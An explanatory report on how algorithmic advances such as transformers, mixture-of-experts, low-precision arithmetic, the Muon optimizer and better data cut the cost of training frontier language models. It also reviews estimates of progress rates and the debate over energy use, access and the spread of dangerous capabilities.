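# Cheaper training of frontier AI models: effects on energy use, access and the spread of dangerous capabilities

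## What training a frontier model costs, and why making it cheaper is called dual-use

Efficiency research in artificial intelligence lets developers reach the same model performance with less computation. Most of it concerns training, the process that turns a large body of data into a working model. Training a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses a lot of electricity. A method that halves the computation roughly halves the cost and electricity use for anyone who learns it, including universities, small firms, leading companies and people with harmful plans. Some researchers have therefore promoted cheaper training as good for the environment and for science, while others have warned that it will give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

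### Training and its unit of measurement

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight, and a large model has billions of weights. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets them during training. The network processes an example, the software compares its output with the desired one, and the algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples, the weights encode patterns in the data that help reduce the error.

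Frontier language models go through two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict text across a very large corpus. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and some reasoning, because these help with prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence this simple process produces. Developers track progress using the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

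Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good attempts by adjusting the weights to make similar ones more likely. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Pretraining loss can therefore miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

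Both stages consist of arithmetic, mostly additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Each of these operations is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.) *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) recommended this total as the standard measure of effort in AI research. Researchers can calculate it from the model's design, it doesn't depend on the hardware, and it tracks the work the machine does and therefore the energy it uses.

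Training AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from the same year, took roughly a thousand times as much, and its successor GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to the Safety Report, as cited by the legal blog Inside Privacy. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below 10^26, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

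Developers spend this much because more training compute has generally produced better models. A larger network can represent more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to learn, but both require more computation. Researchers have found that the improvement follows regular curves, known as scaling laws, in language and in other fields such as protein structure and speech. These curves flatten as compute increases. Many fit a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by the same percentage, so each further reduction of that percentage takes ten times as much compute as the last. For about a decade, larger training runs were the main source of progress. The Safety Report finds that since early 2025 more of the gains have come from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question.

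### What the bill covers

A FLOP count turns into money through the price of chip time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The calculation includes utilisation because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and so do far less than their rated maximum. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining, a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and a chip with a peak of just under 10^15 operations a second. At those rates, a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. An operation in reinforcement learning costs more than one in pretraining because the model has to generate long attempts before they can be rewarded, and chips run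 less efficiently during generation.

These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the weights the company releases. Before that run, developers also pay for smaller trial runs, tests of ideas that fail, the generation of artificial training data, and whole models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs accounted for 9.6% of it. They also made estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both published accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although each company's budget was a small fraction of OpenAI's. The estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12%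 if that model's family is excluded.

In 2019, Schwartz and colleagues had already counted experiments as part of the cost of a research result. They wrote that cost as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the dataset, and H is the number of experiments with different settings. H can be very large. In one Google project, researchers trained over 12,800 networks to search for better network designs.

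Developers also pay for people and data. Staff collect, clean and filter the training text, and the later stages of training take a lot of skilled labour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including salaries, research compute and the cost of serving customers.

A report that someone has trained a model for a surprisingly small sum usually gives the cost of the final run alone. If a leading developer uses nine tenths of its research compute to find out what works, a rival that learns the answer from publications, rumour or the model's outputs can skip much of that search. Denain and Wu expected such rivals to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not, and they draw no firm conclusion from only three companies.

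### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two examples of how far the cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall. Training an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories, to 93% accuracy on a standard collection called ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second example is GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, though this is weaker evidence because the figure is Mosaic's own.

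Such falls have two causes. Hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, rises as manufacturers make better chips. Algorithmic efficiency, the performance a training method yields per unit of training compute, rises as researchers find better methods. Pilz and colleagues combine the two into compute efficiency, or performance per dollar. In their model, an investment *i* buys a compute budget *b* = *h*(*i*), and that budget yields a performance *p* = *a*(*b*), so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Here *h* represents the state of the hardware and *a* the state of the algorithms.

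For the classifier, the gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. Pilz and colleagues cite trends in which the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years and the compute needed for this task halved every nine months. Over four years, that gives a factor of 4 from hardware and about 40 from algorithms. Together they make a factor of about 160, fairly close to the observed 200, so by this estimate most of the saving came from better algorithms.

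A better algorithm reduces the number of operations needed to train a model, so it saves energy on any chip. A cheaper chip doesn't change that number, so it saves energy only if it also uses less energy per operation. Algorithms can also spread through papers or employees who change jobs, while chips have to be manufactured and shipped. In this report, "efficiency research" means work on algorithms.

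Both examples concern the cost of repeating earlier work. The cost of training more capable models rose over the same period. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3.

### Dual-use research

Research is dual-use when its results can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. The standard example is a biology experiment that identifies which mutations let a bird-flu virus spread between mammals. Health agencies can use the result to decide which strains to watch for, but an attacker could use it to make a dangerous strain. The hazard comes from a particular finding, so reviewers can weigh its potential for misuse against its value to vaccine makers, and a journal can print the paper without the sensitive details.

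A paper on training efficiency has no dangerous passage to cut, because a better rule for adjusting a model's weights contains nothing about viruses or computer break-ins. The rule makes training cheaper for every later use, good or bad, so the same paper helps a group building a translation tool for a small language and a group building a tool for fraud. Before the method leads to harm, someone also has to train a model with it, the model has to have a dangerous ability, and someone has to use that ability. A closer comparison from biology is cheaper DNA synthesis, which helps every laboratory.

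Many of the abilities that training produces are also dual-use. A model that writes working code can write malware. A model that finds security flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to companies that want to fix the flaws before release.

By this definition electricity and the personal computer are dual-use too, and few people would conclude that their inventors should have withheld them. How much concern an advance warrants depends on how far it lowers the barrier, for whom, and how bad the worst newly affordable model is. It also depends on whether compute was the barrier in the first place. DeepMind trained AlphaFold with 10^20 FLOP, which was already a modest amount at the time. Cheaper training changes little for models of that size, though Pilz and colleagues note that similarly small biological models could help with weapons. They are concerned with the larger group of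 dangerous capabilities that they expect to appear first in general-purpose models, where compute is a serious obstacle.

### Where the claims come from

The debate is about whether cheaper training saves energy, widens access to AI, and speeds the spread of dangerous capabilities. The first two claims go back to *Green AI*. Schwartz and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation behind leading deep learning results had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They used the term "Red AI" for the practice of getting better results by using ever more computation. To see how common it was, they sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences. At each conference, between 75 and 90% of the sampled papers aimed at accuracy. They wanted researchers to report how much computation each result took and reviewers to judge efficiency alongside accuracy. They expected these changes to shrink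 AI's carbon footprint and open the field, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could do first-rate work.

Producing a single result with fewer operations takes less energy on the same machine, but total energy use may not fall. "Green AI" treats the computation behind a result as proportional to the product of E, the computation per example, D, the size of the training set, and H, the number of hyperparameter experiments. A researcher who reduces E can use the saving to increase D or H, and the product may end up the same or higher.

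In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined what happens when a system needs fewer examples to reach a given performance. They distinguished an access effect, by which more actors reach that performance, from a performance effect, by which everyone gets more out of the data they already hold. They argued that having more actors raises the chance that one of them is malicious. Their example was deepfakes, or faked videos of real people, which would be far less disruptive if each one needed thousands of hours of footage. A system of the time could work from as few as 32 video frames. They did not conclude that efficiency makes the world more dangerous on balance, because defenders gain access too and the net result depends on whether attack or defence benefits more in the field concerned.

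Pilz and colleagues applied this scheme to compute instead of data, which gave the worry its present form. In their account, the developers who spend most on compute will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon. Others then reach it as costs fall, even if the first developer never shares its model. Heim and Pilz call this interval a "critical period" in their plain-language summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, and expect it to be short. 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* raises the extreme possibility that a home computer might one day train a model that once needed a specialised supercomputer.

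The hope that cheaper training will widen access and the fear that it will spread dangerous capabilities both assume that lower prices let more people train models. Schwartz and colleagues had students and researchers in emerging economies in mind, while Pilz and colleagues were concerned about malicious or careless developers, but a lower price makes training more affordable for all of them. Evidence that cheaper training does little for newcomers would therefore weaken both the hope and the fear. The energy claim is separate because it depends on what developers do with the money and electricity they save.

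## How efficiency research cuts the compute a model needs

Researchers have found ways to save compute in nearly every part of training, from the design of the network to the choice of text. The savings differ a lot in size and in who benefits. Better-filtered data helps even a student with one chip, while the move from recurrent networks to transformers, probably the largest saving so far, has helped developers with big budgets far more than those with small ones.

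### The 6ND rule

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute depends mainly on the number of weights, or parameters, and on the number of training tokens. If N is the number of parameters that the network uses for each token and D is the number of tokens, then

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six comes from three rounds of matrix multiplication. The network first computes a prediction. The training software then works backwards through the layers, using one round to find how the error depends on each layer's inputs and another to find how it depends on the weights. Each round takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes six operations in all. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small for short texts and large for very long ones.

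DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because its developer published the inputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Two other estimates are close to this. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, puts the compute at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 in total. The rule gives 222 billion per token, and the comparisons between tokens probably explain most of the difference. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), a paper from outside the company, used standard scaling formulas to predict a total of 2.9 × 10^24 operations.

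A method can save money by reducing N, by reducing D, or by making each operation cheaper.

### Architecture

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, usually of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a chip built to do thousands of operations at once spends much of its time idle. The transformer replaces the running summary with attention, an operation that compares each token directly with the earlier ones. In training, it can do this for all the tokens of a passage at the same time.

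Transformers also learn more from each operation. In the original experiments on English-to-German translation, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP outperformed the best earlier system, a combination of several models that took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) estimates from this and a second comparison that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50.

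Attention needs much more compute as texts get longer, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Newer designs skip or merge some of them. In about half of its attention layers, the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges every four tokens into one entry and uses only the most relevant entries for each token. In the other layers, it merges 128 tokens at a time. Once trained, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed when a million tokens of text are in view. The saving in training is smaller, because DeepSeek began with passages of about 4,000 tokens and introduced selective attention only when passages reached 64,000 tokens.

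The other big architectural change is mixture-of-experts. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides the main block of a layer into many small networks, called experts. A routing step scores the experts for each token and uses only the top few. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 experts, and each token passes through the eight with the highest scores, plus one that handles every token. The model therefore holds 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This lets it store more without a matching increase in compute. Zhao and colleagues report that it needs 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense LLaMA-3.1 405B, and performs similarly or better.

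Estimates of the compute saved by mixture-of-experts alone vary widely. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature up to 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and estimated a factor of two at most. Sanderson and colleagues use seven, from a test in which Google's Switch Transformer reached the quality of a dense model seven times as fast with the same compute per token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports a factor of more than seven for a 17.5-billion-parameter model, designed using more than 300 trial models. Designs have improved since 2023, which explains some of the spread. But the figure in *Towards Greater Leverage* counts only operations and leaves out memory and communication, where a mixture-of-experts model needs more than a dense model.

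All 671 billion parameters have to be held in memory, so the experts are spread over many chips and tokens have to be sent between them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) identifies this traffic as the main limit on training speed unless engineers plan the whole cluster around it. For V3, communication would have taken about as long as computation, so DeepSeek wrote a schedule that overlaps the two and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. If a few experts receive most of the tokens, the chips that hold the others have little to do, so DeepSeek's software adjusts the routing scores after every training step to even out the load. While DeepSeek was training V4, which has up to 1.6 trillion parameters, the loss jumped repeatedly, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. It found two fixes that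 worked, but said it did not fully understand why. A developer without a large cluster and experienced engineers will benefit much less from mixture-of-experts training.

### Balancing model size against data

The 6ND rule fixes only the product of N and D. With a given budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into size. Their fitted rule makes N grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and the field named this rule after their model, Chinchilla. They fitted the pretraining loss as

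L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

A larger model shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. The constant is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable.

The two rules give very different models for the same money. At 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule, as Gundlach and colleagues restate it, calls for about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula calls for about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. When both pairs go into the loss equation, the Chinchilla-style run turns out to match the Kaplan-style model with about a seventh of the compute. (The common shorthand of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 29 billion parameters, which is a less extreme version of the same advice.)

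This saving needs no new software, but it takes about five times as much training text to match the Kaplan-style model, and about fifteen times as much if the developer uses the full compute budget. It was also expensive to find. Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the test models. At those sizes the two rules require nearly the same compute, so small experiments show little of the saving.

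Developers have since deliberately trained models on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. A smaller model trained for longer takes more compute to train, but less each time someone uses it and less to generate the long attempts used in reinforcement learning. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate that some frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount of data.

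### Lower-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a number using more or fewer bits (binary digits). For years, models were usually trained with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits instead halves the memory needed for the numbers stored that way and, in theory, lets a suitable chip do twice as many multiplications a second. The FLOP count stays the same, but each operation can take less time.

Training in an 8-bit format risks rounding errors, because the format covers a narrow range and a single extreme value can make the values scaled with it round to almost nothing. For V3, DeepSeek rescaled values in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. The chips also added up long sums too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the software moved partial sums to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 terms. The most sensitive parts, including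 attention and the routing step, stayed at higher precision throughout. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

Four-bit training came next, with a method Nvidia described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports using it for the first 4.5 trillion tokens of a planned 6 trillion. Training ran about 20% faster than with 16 bits, far short of fourfold, because only some of the multiplications used 4-bit numbers and the software kept the weights in 16 or 32 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several such methods on medium-sized models but leaves open whether its conclusions hold for the largest runs.

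Gains from low-precision arithmetic depend on chips that support it, so they are easy to count twice, once as a better algorithm and once as better hardware. A forum post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes this point and adds that these gains are limited, since no format can use less than one bit per number.

### Better optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into a change in each weight. AdamW, the standard choice for most of the past decade, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set that weight's step size. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a single matrix. An update to that matrix is usually large in a few directions and small in the rest, and Muon makes these sizes roughly equal.

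In matrix terms, Muon replaces an update UΣVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ, which sets every strength in Σ close to 1. An exact calculation would be slow, so it repeats a cheap approximation:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each repetition changes a strength *s* to *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵. For the first eight of V4's ten repetitions, DeepSeek used *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750 and *c* = 2.0315. One repetition with these values raises a strength of 0.1 to 0.34.

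Researchers disagree about how much compute optimizers such as Muon save. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer reached any given loss with 48 to 52% of AdamW's FLOPs, and that the advantage grew slightly with model size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon saved only 10 to 15% of tokens. Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers and tuned AdamW as carefully as the others. The best, including Muon, were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. Many of the larger reported savings seem to come from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW.

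Muon's extra arithmetic also takes time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on the language models when the two were compared by training time. The basic version of Muon used in that test accounted for more than half of the training time. Large developers can avoid much of this delay with better software. DeepSeek chose Muon for V4, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as other adopters. Muon is therefore probably worthwhile at their scale, though the most careful comparison suggests a saving closer to a tenth than a half.

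### Better data

A model learns little from spam, duplicates or broken web pages, so it can reach the same ability with fewer tokens if its dataset is cleaner. Patel and Han tried to separate this effect from improvements to the model. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could get either one without the other.

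The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. For the 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, developers started with a scrape of the whole web and trained a classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model. Such filtering takes labour and some compute, and it uses up a limited supply of text. Most of the datasets in the experiment are different selections from the same web archive.

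The result may not carry over to frontier models. Bad text takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering can hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. The benchmarks also favour clean English prose. The Pile, a dataset rich in code, patents and scientific papers, scored worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think the main value of model research in these years was making much larger training runs possible, which their measure doesn't capture.

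### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek combined several of these savings in V3. It used mixture-of-experts, 8-bit arithmetic, and a dataset with more mathematics and code than its predecessor's, but kept the AdamW optimizer. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the technical report breaks down the cost as follows:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
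| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training stages | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are believable. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the pretraining chip time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. That is a third of the peak speed that Denain and Wu assumed, and within their normal range. Sanderson and colleagues compare the total chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for LLaMA-3.1 405B. Meta had slightly better chips and got a similar or worse result.

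The dollar figure is much lower than the full cost of developing V3. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The table also omits the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek transferred to V3 through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It covers only chip-hours at an assumed rental price, not salaries, the gathering and cleaning of data, or what DeepSeek actually paid for its chips. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, roughly 10 to 23%, DeepSeek's research compute alone would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

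Over the next year and a half, DeepSeek developed a successor, V4-Flash, that took about a quarter less compute to train than V3. It has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model beat the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks.

### Why some savings grow with scale

Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to explain such a large estimate.

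They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, gave a factor of 1.17. A better way of marking the order of the tokens gave 1.44, and AdamW gave 1.67 over the simplest optimizer. The gains also overlapped, so the full set of changes gave a factor of only 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the move from LSTMs. Even with generous allowances from the literature for mixture-of-experts, data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

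Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widened with compute. As training compute C increased, the loss above its minimum fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and as C^−0.093 for the transformer. With those exponents, the transformer's compute advantage at equal loss grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A modern transformer and one with 2017-style components improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the later refinements help small and large models about equally.

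Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move to transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352, the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla together for 88%. A developer with only 10^16 FLOP of compute would have gained a factor of about 20 over the same period, less than the factor of 32 from better chips under ten years of Moore's law.

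The exact total is very uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several powers of ten. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The general pattern is more certain, because the gap was already widening within the range the experiments covered. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in small GPT-style models. Techniques they had classed in advance as useful at any scale gave a combined factor of up to 3.5, while those they had classed as dependent on scale made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect as size increased.

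If this is right, developers with the most compute benefit most from such discoveries, and they are also more likely to make them, since a method that helps only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small test. It also means that part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be old ideas producing larger gains as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now accepts that this effect, together with better data, may explain much of the efficiency gain that earlier studies attributed to new algorithms.

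Small developers have gained more from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Nanochat, a small open project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it takes $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold drop might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips, and 8 from better data. This split is a guess by someone who has never trained a language model, but the large share for data agrees with what Patel and Han measured at a similar scale.

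## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Experiments on single techniques, such as those by Gundlach and colleagues, show where the savings come from. To measure the overall rate, researchers compare whole models from different years and calculate how much less training compute a newer model needed to match an older one. Three such comparisons put the yearly reduction at about threefold, sixfold and up to sixtyfold. A hundredfold reduction takes more than four years at the lowest rate and just over one year at the highest.

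### Threefold a year, from pretraining loss

The historical baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Each result shows how well a model predicted the text. They then took the Chinchilla loss equation and let both of its terms shrink over time as methods improve:

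L = (A / N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−ht)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods reduce the errors due to limited model size and limited data. The formula omits the constant, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. Improvement at rate g lowers the loss as much as N growing at rate g/α, and improvement at rate h lowers it as much as D growing at rate h/β. Compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods have the same effect as compute growing at a rate of g/α + h/β.

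In the fitted model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold reduction per year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which later writers usually round to three. Of about 90 versions of the equation tested, the ten that predicted held-out models best gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months.

The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to distinguish. The fit also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text. The 22,000-fold total saving comes from extending the yearly rate over nine years, and the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. A bigger limitation today is that the data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so the estimate excludes gains from reinforcement learning.

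### Sixfold a year, from linked benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, do capture those later gains. But most are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by linking 38 of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted

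score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Many models had taken several of the same tests, which lets the fit place old and new models on one scale. On that scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

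The next step was to separate capability bought with compute from capability gained through better methods:

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the team needed models that shared a training recipe and differed in compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

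e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Using the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20, the compute needed falls fourfold a year; using the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12, it falls twentyfold. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. After adding statistical error, Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range for the yearly factor from 1 (no progress) to 50. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Estimating k from every model with known compute lowers the yearly factor to 2.7, although that method probably credits compute with some of the gains from better algorithms. A simple regression raises it to 20.

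### Up to sixtyfold a year, from catch-up

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. In an online analysis from December 2025, another researcher measured it directly for models released between 2023 and 2025, scoring capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, the researcher identified every model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through these models.

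The median trend was a sixteenfold fall in compute each year, with individual capability levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. An average that gave more weight to the levels with the most record-setters was 57-fold, which the researcher rounded to sixty. The researcher didn't take that figure at face value, and gave a best guess of twentyfold with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

As a check, the researcher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on the tests. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about fortyfold in a year. The newer model had reasoning training, but the two were also very close in performance before any such training, so reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. This is only one pair, and the researcher chose models that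 were both unusually efficient for their time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had done nearly the same calculation in an appendix. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but they trusted these less than their main estimate because there were few models at each capability level. The researcher who did the catch-up analysis replied that the shortage of models is worse in the main estimate, since its value for k comes from only twelve models, all from one company. Both criticisms seem right.

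### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between estimates arises because some measure progress by loss and others by benchmark scores. Measuring only loss would show almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, because it would miss the gains from reinforcement learning that benchmarks capture.

These estimates also count a shift of compute from training to use as a saving. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, so it uses more compute each time someone runs it. The catch-up analysis scored such models at their highest effort, but its compute figures generally covered only pretraining. The researcher thought this mattered little for the most serious risks, because running a model on one task usually costs little. In one experiment, AI agents produced working software exploits for about $24 each. A critic replied that running costs do matter for the hardest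 tasks that models can currently do. These costs matter less to someone planning a single attack than to a university or company that uses a model all day.

The estimates also start from different models. The first model to reach a capability is often wasteful because its developer was in a hurry and had money to spend. A later model can match it with much less compute using methods that were already known. Ho, Denain and colleagues give an extreme case in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly rate of algorithmic progress would give 5^12, or about 240 million-fold a year. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

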